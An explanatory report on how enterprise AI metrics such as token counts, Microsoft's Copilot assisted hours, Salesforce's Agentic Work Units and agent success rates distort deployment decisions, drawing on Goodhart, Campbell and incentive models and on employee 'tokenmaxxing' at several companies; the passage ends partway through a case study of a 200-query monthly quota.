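# When enterprise AI metrics become targets: how counts of usage, tasks and hours saved shape deployment

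## What are enterprise AI metrics, and how does a measure become a target?

Enterprise AI metrics are the numbers a company keeps about its own use of AI, such as how many employees open the tools, how much text the models process, how many tasks run without a person, and how many working hours the tools appear to save. Managers follow these numbers on dashboards and cite them in budget papers. They rely on them because the results a company wants from AI, higher profit or better service, take a long time to appear and are hard to trace to any one tool.

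An imaginary company gives its office staff an AI assistant for drafting documents. After six months the dashboard shows 10,000 hours saved, which the software calculated by counting 60,000 drafts and crediting each with ten minutes. A committee compares this figure with those from the other AI trials, finds it the largest, and extends the assistant to every department. The committee may well be right, but it is relying on an assumed time saving for each draft, which none of its members has observed. They don't know whether anyone needed the drafts, how long colleagues spent correcting them, or how staff used any time they saved.

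The 10,000 hours are a proxy measure, a number that stands in for something harder to observe, here the assistant's value to the company. Extending the assistant is a scaling decision, which is a choice to take an AI system from a trial to more staff, customers or tasks, or to stop it. A proxy measure becomes a target once someone asks or presses people to reach a certain level of it, or rewards them for doing so. Nobody in the example has set a target, but whoever runs the next trial now knows what kind of number to report to get funding.

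### How far each number stands from value

The common metrics fall into five groups, ordered here roughly from the furthest from value to the nearest.

| Group | Typical numbers | What else must hold before a rise means value |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Tokens, active users | People use the tool for work that matters, and it helps them |
| Activity | Tasks automated, share of code written by AI | The output is correct and somebody needed it |
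| Time | Hours saved | The old way really took that long, checking does not eat up the gain, and the free time goes to something useful |
| Money | Hours saved multiplied by a wage | Costs fall or output rises by that amount |
| Outcomes | Sales, error rates, customers served | The AI system caused the change |

Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads or writes, and vendors often bill by them. A token count therefore measures cost at least as much as benefit. But according to PYMNTS's *Finance Teams Are Done Flying Blind on AI Costs* (2026), companies spent two years pushing employees toward bigger models and heavier use, and treated the consumption itself as a success.

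Measures from different groups can give very different results. *A 50-year-old economics law* (Lopopolo, 2026) cites a working paper that followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software over several steps, raised the number of lines of code by 741% and the number of software releases by 20%. A manager would conclude from the first figure that the developers had become eight times as productive, and from the second that they had improved by a fifth. Both figures can be accurate, but even the second is only a count of releases, and a release can be useless.

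Money figures deserve more suspicion than their place in the table suggests. If the company in the example values an hour at $50, its 10,000 hours become $500,000. This looks like an accounting figure, but the multiplication adds no evidence. The $500,000 won't appear in the company's accounts unless it hires fewer people, pays less overtime or sells more.

Outcome metrics, such as sales and error rates, come closest to what the company cares about, but they move for many reasons. A new price list or a quiet season can outweigh the effect of a drafting tool. Usage figures arrive every day and leave little doubt about which tool produced them, so it is reasonable to look at them early on, when the company mainly wants to know whether anyone has taken up the tool. Jake Paul, an analyst at the research firm Kyle and Co, said in an interview published in June 2026 by SHRM, an association of human-resources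 professionals, that whether people are using a tool is a question about adoption, while tokens per quarter is a performance metric. He said firms should not evaluate the two in the same way.

### Who reads the numbers, and what they decide

Vendors supply many of these metrics and say openly what they are for. OpenAI's *How to connect AI usage to business value* (2026) describes an administrator's console that shows usage and cost data alongside information about tasks and outcomes. The console is meant for administrators and business leaders who want to know where AI creates value and "where to invest next".

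Different readers look at different metrics on the same dashboard. Someone renewing software licences will look at active users, since an unused licence is an obvious waste. A finance department setting next year's budget will look at tokens and their price. A committee choosing among trials tends to want hours or money, because it can use either to compare a legal tool with a call-centre tool. Staffing planners also use hours, since they can convert 10,000 of them into between five and six years of one person's full-time work.

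Metrics can lead firms to cut AI programmes as well as expand them. Dobson (2026), in *Employers cut back on AI as costs soar*, describes employers cutting back as token bills rose and returns stayed hard to find. A firm that cuts AI spending because its token count is high relies on the same proxy as a firm that treats a high count as success, and it may drop a system that was worth its price.

Metrics reach individual employees through performance reviews. Paul told SHRM that the path from an informal leaderboard to a team objective, and then to a rated skill in a review, is short. He bet that within twelve months "AI fluency" would be a rated competency at a meaningful share of large employers, based on some measure of usage volume. This is one analyst's forecast, and he offered no count to support it. The sequence is still plausible, because employers can attach more consequences to the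 number at each step without anyone deciding that tokens are the goal.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The worry about what happens when a measure becomes a target is about fifty years old, and its best-known version comes from central banking. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how much money British people and companies would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this finding as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on bank lending, because if the relationship held, interest rates alone could control the money supply.

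The Bank lifted the limits in 1971, and within a couple of years the equation had failed. Hacche's 1974 study, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew significantly faster than the forecast in eight of the ten. For narrow money, mostly cash and current accounts, the error was significant in only two. Hacche's main explanation was that, once the limits were gone, banks began competing for large deposits by offering better interest, which gave people a new reason to hold broad money.

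Goodhart noticed that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure was almost always in whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He turned this into a "jocular footnote" at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), his reposted first-person account, the footnote said that a pattern economists have observed in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He calls the line a throwaway, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The targets he was discussing were for the money stock, not inflation, as Lopopolo mistakenly says. Some later support came from a comparison of developed economies by an economist named Andersen. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* summarises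 his finding that in each country the targeted kind of money behaved differently from the other kinds.

In the British episode, banks competed for deposits because new rules made it profitable, and a relationship estimated under the old rules stopped applying without anyone having to cheat. Something similar can happen to a company that runs an AI trial with volunteers and finds that the heaviest users get the most done. Those volunteers used the tool when it helped. Once the company expects heavy use from everybody, the link between use and results may disappear.

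Most people now quote Goodhart's law in a wording that comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's essay on the auditing of British universities (Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern credited the idea to an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it helps to tell one student from another. This complaint is narrower than the quotation suggests, and it applies easily to AI. If a company requires employees to open the assistant four days a week and everyone does, the count of active users no longer separates those who find it useful from those who open it and close it again.

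The psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, identified the problem independently. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) proposed two laws. The more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example of police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, illustrates both. Some officers made the rate misleading by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. Officers also corrupted the justice process itself by helping a burglar get a lighter sentence in return for confessions to other burglaries, some of which the burglar had probably not committed.

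The three formulations make different claims, and none is a law in the sense that physics has laws. Goodhart's is about a statistical relationship that fails when a policy relies on it. Strathern's is about a measure that stops being useful, and as worded it allows no exceptions. Campbell's is a matter of degree, because the problem grows as people make more use of the number, and it is the only one that includes damage to the work itself. Campbell's is the most useful for companies because it implies that a token count should do little harm on a dashboard nobody acts on and much more in a pay review. Campbell described the supporting evidence as "predominantly anecdotal" and noted that some indicators, such as the American cost-of-living index, had stayed relatively free of distortion.

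In what follows, Goodhart's law means the common reading: a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target.

### Two routes from a target to a bad decision

A target can distort a company's choices because people change what they do to raise the number. Some of this is gaming, which means raising the number without producing what it was meant to indicate. For example, an employee might climb a token leaderboard by having an AI system work on tasks nobody needs. Some of it is more innocent, as when a team focuses on the part of the job that gets counted. Managers can also fall into surrogation, which means treating the measure as if it were the goal.

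Choosing a metric closer to value does not remove this problem. Campbell describes a public employment office whose staff held quick, ineffective interviews when they were rated by the number of cases they handled. When the office instead rated them by an outcome, the number of people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

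A measure can also fail when people use it to choose between systems, even if nobody lies or changes their behaviour. Suppose a company tries out many AI systems, and every team estimates its hours saved honestly but sometimes too high or too low. A committee then extends the systems with the biggest numbers. Those systems are likely to be good, but their estimates are also likely to have erred upward, so on average the dashboard overstates the benefit of the systems the committee picks. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant called this kind of failure regressive in a 2018 classification. ModelThinkers, which summarises the classification, gives the example of a basketball team chosen by height, whose players may lack fitness or coordination.

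A model in You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, helps to put a size on the effect. It concerns scientific papers and reviewers' scores, but the arithmetic applies to any ranking by an imperfect number. Let *T* be the true worth of an item, Δ the error of a cheap judgement about it, and *q* the share of judgements that rest on a proper check. The score is then

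*S* = *T* + (1 − *q*)Δ.

The errors average zero and have nothing to do with true worth. If *r* is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of true worth, the correlation between score and truth is

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*).

When errors vary as much as true worth does (*r* = 1), the correlation is about 0.71 with no checking (*q* = 0), 0.89 when *q* is one half, and 1 with full checking (*q* = 1).

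Suppose the company's average trial saved 4,000 hours, compared with the 10,000 reported for the assistant. If true savings and errors are both normally distributed, with *r* = 1 and no checking, the best guess for the assistant's true savings is 7,000 hours. The other 3,000 hours are error that the committee selected for. With *q* at one half, the best guess rises to 8,800. An audit that found the estimates accurate on average would miss this problem, because the company's total across all its trials could be almost exactly right while the figures for the systems it chose to extend were far too high.

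Real errors in hours saved may not average zero. If every team leaves out the time spent on checking, all the figures are too high, and the selection effect adds to the overstatement. The choice of where to run a trial can also inflate the results. Campbell mentions rumours of education programmes that admitted only the pupils with the lowest test scores, since unusually low scores tend to rise on the next test anyway. A company can do the same unintentionally by trying out a tool in the department that has just had its worst quarter.

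The two routes call for at least partly different remedies. A company that takes AI use out of its bonuses and reviews gives employees less reason to inflate the numbers, but its committee will keep choosing overstated winners as long as it ranks noisy estimates. The committee may also be slow to look for errors. *Goodhart's law* describes how authorities that set a target often want to show they met it, and may let manipulation pass to claim success. An executive who has promised the board 10,000 saved hours has much the same incentive.

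Checking counters both. In a second part of their model, You and colleagues let an author divide effort between real work and looking good. Looking good helps only when nobody checks, so its return is (1 − *q*)γ, where γ is how well polish works on an unchecked judge. Once that return reaches the return on the first bit of real work, the author's best choice is to do no real work. This condition does not depend on *r*, the noise in the scores, so people can start to game a metric as soon as they benefit from doing so, even if it has tracked value closely for years.

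## How are hours saved and tasks automated counted?

The imaginary company in the previous section credited each AI draft with ten minutes. Microsoft does much the same for customers of Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. Its Copilot Dashboard shows managers "Copilot assisted hours", an estimate of how many hours Copilot helped employees over the past 28 days, and converts the figure into dollars. The March 2025 version of the dashboard's documentation includes the formula.

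### Copilot assisted hours

Microsoft sorts what people do with Copilot into three kinds of action. When a user asks for a summary of a meeting, Microsoft counts the full length of the meeting as time saved. It counts six minutes for each search or summary of other material, and six minutes each time a user creates or edits something, such as drafting an email or formatting a spreadsheet. Microsoft then multiplies the total by an hourly rate, which is $72 unless the customer changes it.

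If an employee uses Copilot over four weeks to summarise four one-hour meetings, produce 20 summaries of emails and documents, and write ten drafts, the formula gives seven assisted hours, worth $504.

| Action | Credit | Assisted hours | How the employee could have saved nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four meeting summaries | One hour each | 4 | They had sat through all four meetings |
| 20 email and document summaries | Six minutes each | 2 | They would never have read the originals |
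| Ten drafts | Six minutes each | 1 | They rewrote every draft |

Meetings account for more than half of the total, and Microsoft cites no study to support the credit it gives for them. For a one-hour meeting, it credits an hour whether or not the employee attended. An employee who skips the meeting and spends five minutes on the summary saves about 55 minutes, but one who attends saves at most the time they would have spent writing up notes. Microsoft also credits each user separately, so if ten people attend the same one-hour meeting and each ask for a summary, they produce ten assisted hours. If a company cut its meetings from an hour to thirty minutes, it would free up a lot of time, but its assisted hours would go down.

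Microsoft bases its six-minute credits on research, but applies the findings well beyond the tasks studied. In one study, 163 office workers retrieved information from files, emails and calendars six minutes faster with Copilot. Microsoft applies that result to every prompt in Copilot's work chat, and to every summary of a document or an email thread. An employee who asks the same question three times because the first two answers were poor is therefore credited with saving 18 minutes. In the other study, 147 workers drafted a blog post six minutes faster. Microsoft applies this result to rewriting a passage and to creating an Excel formula, though it warns that creation is especially hard to reduce to a single number.

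Suppose the employee in the example attended all four meetings and would have spent ten minutes on notes for each, and that half the summaries and half the drafts saved six minutes each while the rest saved nothing. The true saving is then two hours and ten minutes, worth $156 at Microsoft's rate. The formula can also undercount. It credits six minutes for creating a presentation, even if the employee would otherwise have spent an afternoon on the slides.

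Assisted hours are gross hours saved, the total time an AI system is supposed to have saved. Net hours saved would subtract the time that users and their colleagues spend on prompting, checking and repairing, but Microsoft's formula has no term for this. Microsoft is largely open about the metric's limits, calling it a "general estimate" and saying that the method will change.

Microsoft did change the method. Its formula at first left out Intelligent Recap, a Teams feature that writes up meetings automatically. In *Copilot Dashboard* (2025), a notice to administrators first published in May, Microsoft announced that it would start including meetings whose recap a user had opened. It warned that the hours and dollar values would increase, "including for prior months". Microsoft completed the change in early December 2025, after rescheduling it several times. The dashboard shows the previous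 six months, so a manager who compared a printout from the end of August with the dashboard at Christmas could have found that the hours saved in July had gone up. A company that had promised its board a 20% rise over the old figure might have reached it without anyone working differently.

A loss of data also made the dashboard's assisted hours too low from September 6 to November 3, 2025. Microsoft's *Alternate calculation for "Total meeting hours summarized or recapped"* gave customers a way to estimate the correct figure: divide August's meeting hours by August's number of summaries and recaps, then multiply the result by the number of summaries and recaps in the affected month. For example, if August had 1,000 hours and 1,250 summaries and recaps, 1,500 summaries and recaps in September would become 1,200 hours. Microsoft noted that this works only if people's behaviour stayed mostly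 stable.

A November 2025 guide to a related Microsoft report keeps the $72 default and repeats the promise of further changes, so the six-minute credits may have changed since. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed a feature in development that would estimate assisted hours for AI agents as well.

Assisted hours are most safely read as a usage count that gives extra weight to long meetings. They can show that one department uses Copilot more than another, as long as the definition stays the same. Because the count is expressed in hours, people can easily read more into it, and some of Microsoft's own material encourages this. Microsoft's *Copilot Business Outcome (Copilot Business Impact) report (preview)*, a template for analysts, is meant to help answer several questions, including how to increase assisted hours among employees who are less active with Copilot. A manager could do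 that by getting them to summarise more meetings.

### Agentic Work Units

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software and AI agents that work inside it, counts tasks instead of hours, using a unit it calls the Agentic Work Unit (AWU). *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* defines the unit as one discrete task accomplished by an AI agent, but its examples are looser than that. Salesforce counts a unit when an agent processes a prompt, completes a chain of reasoning or, most importantly in its view, uses a software tool.

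A customer might ask an agent for a refund. The agent reads the request, looks up the order and tries to issue the refund, but the payment system returns an error and the agent passes the case to a person. This probably counts as several units by Salesforce's examples, because the agent processed a prompt and used two tools, even though the customer has not received a refund. Salesforce does not state that the customer's problem must be solved for a unit to count.

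Salesforce argues that the unit improves on counting tokens. In its launch statement, *The Agentic Work Unit*, the company said that tokens measure only "how much an AI talks". Salesforce executive Madhav Thattai said in Axios' *Salesforce takes on "tokenmaxxing"* that he could use up any number of tokens by running a coding agent in endless loops that led to nothing. Salesforce therefore looks at tokens and work units together. According to Constellation Research's *Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit* (2026), Salesforce president Patrick Stokes said that the ratio lets the company spot a customer who consumes "a ton of tokens" without getting much work done, and offer help.

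This argument is reasonable, because an agent that reasons for a long time and never acts will have a bad ratio, and a firm would want to know about it. But the ratio also improves if a designer splits one update to a customer's record into five tool calls. And by Salesforce's own account, the tasks that need the fewest tokens are ones such as triggering a preset workflow or calling another program, which companies could automate long before they had AI agents.

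In February 2026 Salesforce reported a total to date of 2.4 billion units, including 771 million in the latest quarter. For the following quarter it reported 1.6 billion, an increase of 111%, which should have brought the total to 4.0 billion, but Salesforce gave it as 3.8 billion. It also said that work by customer-service agents had grown 66% to 232 million units, but growth from the 129 million it had reported a quarter earlier would be 80%. Salesforce may have corrected its earlier counts or changed what it includes. Its explanation of the unit mentions neither, and an outsider cannot tell whether it did either.

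When Axios reported on Salesforce's new metric, it objected that Salesforce designed the formula, defines the unit and controls the benchmarks, with no outside audit. Salesforce has also described the unit inconsistently. It told Axios that the formula is complex, that its output is unique to each customer, and that it shows how much customers get for their money, but Salesforce's own explanation describes a measure of the total volume of work on the platform. In February, chief executive Marc Benioff told investors, "We're still trying to figure out exactly what these numbers mean for us," according to Constellation Research.

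### Counting only the tasks that succeed

A firm can instead count a task only when the agent gets it right, and report the failures next to the successes. OpenAI does this for the coding agents that its own researchers use. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finish a research task without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

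The rates for particular kinds of work were much further apart. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. These two rates cover a different period from the 46%, so they are not components of it, but they show that an overall rate can be a poor guide to a particular job. A company with figures like these would do well to use agents for monitoring and keep people writing the code that runs models.

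An overall success rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose a team gives its agents only these two kinds of work, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25%. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall rate is about 36%. If the team learns what the agents are good at and raises that share to three fifths, the overall rate rises to about 57%. OpenAI warned of this possibility and said that its figures do not isolate changes in capability. The change is still good for the business, because the team has learned to delegate better, but it does not mean that the agents can now do the jobs they used to fail.

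Someone also has to decide what counts as success. According to an earlier edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, an AI classifier judged the outcomes of the agents' work for January to July, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two reports may not be directly comparable.

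The September report also shows that the count of automated tasks depends heavily on whether it includes only those completed "without human intervention". Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. A company that counted every successful task in that range as automated would therefore report more than twice as many as one that counted only those completed without help.

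AI companies differ in how they measure the share of work done by AI. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) compares OpenAI's rate with an index from Anthropic, whose Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the time a person would need and relies partly on ratings produced by Claude. Both figures could be read as the share of research that AI does, but readers can infer little about one from the other.

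OpenAI also publishes activity counts. In mid-August, its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. By October, the average was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI. This number would double if agents took twice as long to do the same work. OpenAI acknowledges in its September report that such indicators are easy to gather but hard to interpret, and that success rates are more useful but harder to develop and validate.

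OpenAI similarly advises its customers to start with one workflow and define what a completed task means there, such as a resolved support case or a code change that passes its tests, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Proposes ‘Useful Intelligence Per Dollar’ Scorecard For Enterprise AI Spending*. OpenAI says a growing bill in its administrator's console could come from waste, productive experimentation or a workflow that the business is starting to depend on, so the bill alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

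Measuring a success rate will take most firms more work than counting usage, because somebody has to check the results. OpenAI, like Salesforce, also has an interest in how its own agents score. But managers can see from a published success rate of 25% where not to use the product, which they couldn't see from a count of work units.

### Asking people, and timing them

The simplest way to find out how much time AI saves is to ask the people who use it, which is how the UK government got the savings figures it reported from its Copilot trials. Employees know things that software cannot log, such as whether a summary contained anything they needed. But to report time saved, they have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, which they never observe.

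METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared developers' estimates of the time AI saved them with timed work in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, who listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. For work that would have taken 100 hours without AI, a count based on their estimates afterwards would have shown 20 hours saved, although the work would have taken 119 hours.

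The slowdown in METR's first trial applies only to the tools of early 2025, and the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about why the results are unreliable. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

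The time saved became harder to measure because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and they were probably the ones who expected the most from AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. If the developer holds back those two, the trial finds a saving of 10%, but the average over all ten is 26%. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. Timing tasks also became harder because developers worked on something else while an agent was running.

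METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound and that developers were likely getting more of a speed-up in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data only very weak evidence of how much more. A company that wants to time its own staff may run into the same obstacle, because it is harder to find people willing to work without a tool as the tool becomes more useful.

Self-reported gains have meanwhile grown much larger. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

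Even with perfect timings, a count of hours saved measures speed, which can differ from value. METR's example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. If the dashboard takes an hour with AI and would have taken ten by hand, the usual arithmetic counts nine hours saved. But if it was not important, the researcher would never have built it by hand, and has spent an hour that could have gone to something else. AI makes many such tasks quick enough to be tempting, so the count of hours saved can grow while nobody has any more free time than before. The count can also understate AI's value, because it misses much of the value of work that nobody could have attempted without AI.

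METR looked closely at the seven respondents who had put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial and marked down their own impressions, an explanation METR weakly favours. The sample also has limits, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

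METR's 2025 trial found a gap of about 40 percentage points between the believed and measured effects, but the evidence is too thin to subtract that gap from every self-report. The trial, which had 16 developers, was the only study METR knew of that had asked for estimates and measured the effect with the same people and the same metric. Surveys in general find larger gains than experiments, but some of the difference may reflect better tools, because most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys are more recent. The trial is good evidence that skilled people can get even the direction of the effect wrong, but it does not show how wrong they are about the agents they use now.

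METR has since tried a design that avoids some of these problems. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that users of the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. A company could use the same method to decide whether an upgrade is worth its price, at least for work that resembles the test, but it would not learn how many hours either model saves compared with using no AI.

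## What do employees do when AI use becomes a target?

In early 2026, employees at several large technology companies were giving AI systems work that nobody needed, because their employers were counting how much AI they used. People in the industry called this "tokenmaxxing". News reports describe fairly well how employees do it but are a poor guide to how common it is. The best evidence of how common it is comes from a Chinese medical-device company that kept the text of every question its staff asked an AI assistant.

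### Token counts at Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

At Meta, an employee used company data to build a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude models. It ranked more than 85,000 employees by the tokens they used, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". The Information reported that employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each on average, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. At Anthropic's list prices this would have cost $900 million, though Meta probably pays much less.

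Engineers at Meta told Gergely that many colleagues were running an AI agent that used huge numbers of tokens and achieved little. They said that the people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, and that anyone at Meta could see this by reading their prompts. Meta took the leaderboard down soon after The Information's report. One engineer guessed that Meta had wanted the extra use all along so that it could train its next coding model on the records.

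Amazon had an official target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Some employees used MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building AI agents, to push up their token counts. Officially the counts played no part in performance reviews, but one employee told the Financial Times, "Managers are looking at it."

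Amazon closed one of these leaderboards, Kirorank, in May (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked employees not to use AI for its own sake (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). Amazon said the dashboard had never been a formal or approved tool. It has also adopted a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*).

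In October Amazon went further in a memo to its engineers, which Terkowitz (2026) made public in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo calls metrics such as token use and tool adoption "deeply flawed" and warns that they could raise costs if people treat them as targets. But it also says they "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and that engineers may use them, with care, when thinking about their careers. It asks managers to find out why their lightest users hold back, and to check whether the heaviest users' output has risen along with their use. If AI does not help an engineer's work, the memo calls that "a finding, not a failing" and says the engineer should write down why.

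The correlation may well be real but still a poor basis for judging people. Amazon's best teams may also be the most eager to try new tools, in which case they would have delivered more than other teams anyway. If Goodhart's law holds here, telling engineers that token counts matter for their careers will also weaken the correlation.

Gergely's account of Microsoft comes from one unnamed software engineer. Microsoft's dashboards track token use and how much of its code AI writes. The engineer, who was fairly new to the company and worried about job security, only wanted to avoid appearing to use too little AI. So the engineer asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, which took about ten times as long as looking up the answers, and had it prototype features with no intention of building them. The engineer also gave an agent tasks that would have been faster to do by hand,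 then watched it fail. Gergely reports no change at Microsoft in response.

Salesforce tells its customers that tokens measure only how much an AI talks, but it set a minimum its own engineers had to spend on them. An engineer there told Gergely that in April the minimum was $100 a month for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor, both coding tools. Engineers could also look up what any colleague had spent, and many aimed to spend slightly more than the average. If everyone does that, the average rises and they all have to spend more to stay above it.

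Most of this evidence comes from unnamed employees, and there are fewer independent sources than the amount of coverage suggests. For instance, The Decoder and *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) both rely on the same Financial Times report about Amazon. An Amazon executive told staff to stop using AI for its own sake, which supports the report because there would be little reason to say this unless some of them were doing it. But one engineer's admission doesn't show how many people at Microsoft do the same.

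The form of the target probably affects how people game it. A leaderboard always offers a higher place to reach, so a few competitive people can waste a great deal. A minimum gives nobody a reason to go far beyond it, so many people will probably waste a little each. Amazon's weekly target should cause the least waste, because an employee could presumably meet it with one question a week. That also means Amazon would learn little from reaching 80% about whether AI had become part of anyone's work.

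### Why rewarding use produces padding

Management researchers described this problem long before companies began measuring AI use. In a 1975 essay, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, Steven Kerr collected cases of organisations that hoped for one kind of behaviour and rewarded another. Universities, for example, hoped that professors would teach well but promoted them for publishing, so a professor who neglected teaching was responding sensibly to the rewards.

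Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom built a mathematical model of the problem in 1991. In it, workers divide their effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some tasks much better than others. A stronger reward for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest, so an employer who cares about all of them may do best with weak rewards or a flat salary. For example, a school that pays teachers according to test scores may get less teaching of what the tests don't cover.

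George Baker's papers of 1992 and 2002 come closest to tokenmaxxing, because they deal with measures that workers can raise through actions of no use to the employer. A small version of the 2002 model shows how much this can cost. An employee can put effort *a*₁ into useful AI use and effort *a*₂ into padding, meaning useless activity that raises the count. Both raise the count equally, so the dashboard shows *a*₁ + *a*₂, but only *a*₁ has any value to the company. Effort costs the employee ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²), so each extra bit is harder than the last. If the company pays *b* for each unit of the count, the employee chooses the two efforts to maximise

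*b*(*a*₁ + *a*₂) − ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²).

An employee gains *b* from one more unit of useful effort and gives up *a*₁ to supply it, so the employee adds effort until *a*₁ = *b*. The same reasoning gives *a*₂ = *b* for padding. Half of the count is therefore padding, whatever the size of the reward.

The surplus is the value of the useful work minus the cost of all the effort. The payment drops out, because it only moves money from the company to the employee. This leaves

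*a*₁ − ½(*a*₁² + *a*₂²) = *b* − *b*².

| Reward *b* | Count on the dashboard | Value of useful work | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The surplus is greatest, at ¼, when the reward *b* is ½. If the company doubles the reward to 1, the count also doubles, but the surplus falls to zero. A manager who looked only at the dashboard would think the stronger reward had worked.

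Without padding, the company could set *b* at 1, the employee would choose *a*₁ = 1, and the surplus would be ½. Padding therefore eliminates at least half of what the company and the employee could have gained together. If the company still sets *b* at 1 when employees can pad, the surplus falls to zero. In Baker's 2002 paper, the loss depends on the angle between the actions that raise the measure and those that raise value. Here the angle is 45 degrees, and the square of its cosine, ½, is the share of the possible surplus that the company can still get. With a metric that is harder to pad, the angle is smaller and the company can get closer to the full surplus of ½.

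This version of the model leaves out the company's token bill, so padding costs the company more than *b* − *b*² suggests. It also assumes that padding takes no time away from useful work, though in practice the two compete for the same hours. Finally, it assumes that employees have no reason to use AI without a reward. Real employees may use it because it helps them, and the more they do so without a reward, the weaker the case for paying them to use it.

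### A quota of 200 queries a month

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company with operations across China, which it calls MedTech Corp. The company built an AI assistant that could search its technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to put together a customer profile and sales pitch in about ten minutes, instead of 40 to 60 by hand. On March 1, 2025, the company opened the assistant to all of its roughly 5,000 non-production staff. By the end of the month, only 14.8% had tried it.

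On March 31, the chief executive's office ordered all employees to submit at least 200 queries a month to the assistant. Those who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and those who missed it repeatedly would be fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. By the end of April, 46% of staff had used the assistant at least once. That rose to 59.1% by the end of June, which left about two in five who had never used it despite the fines.

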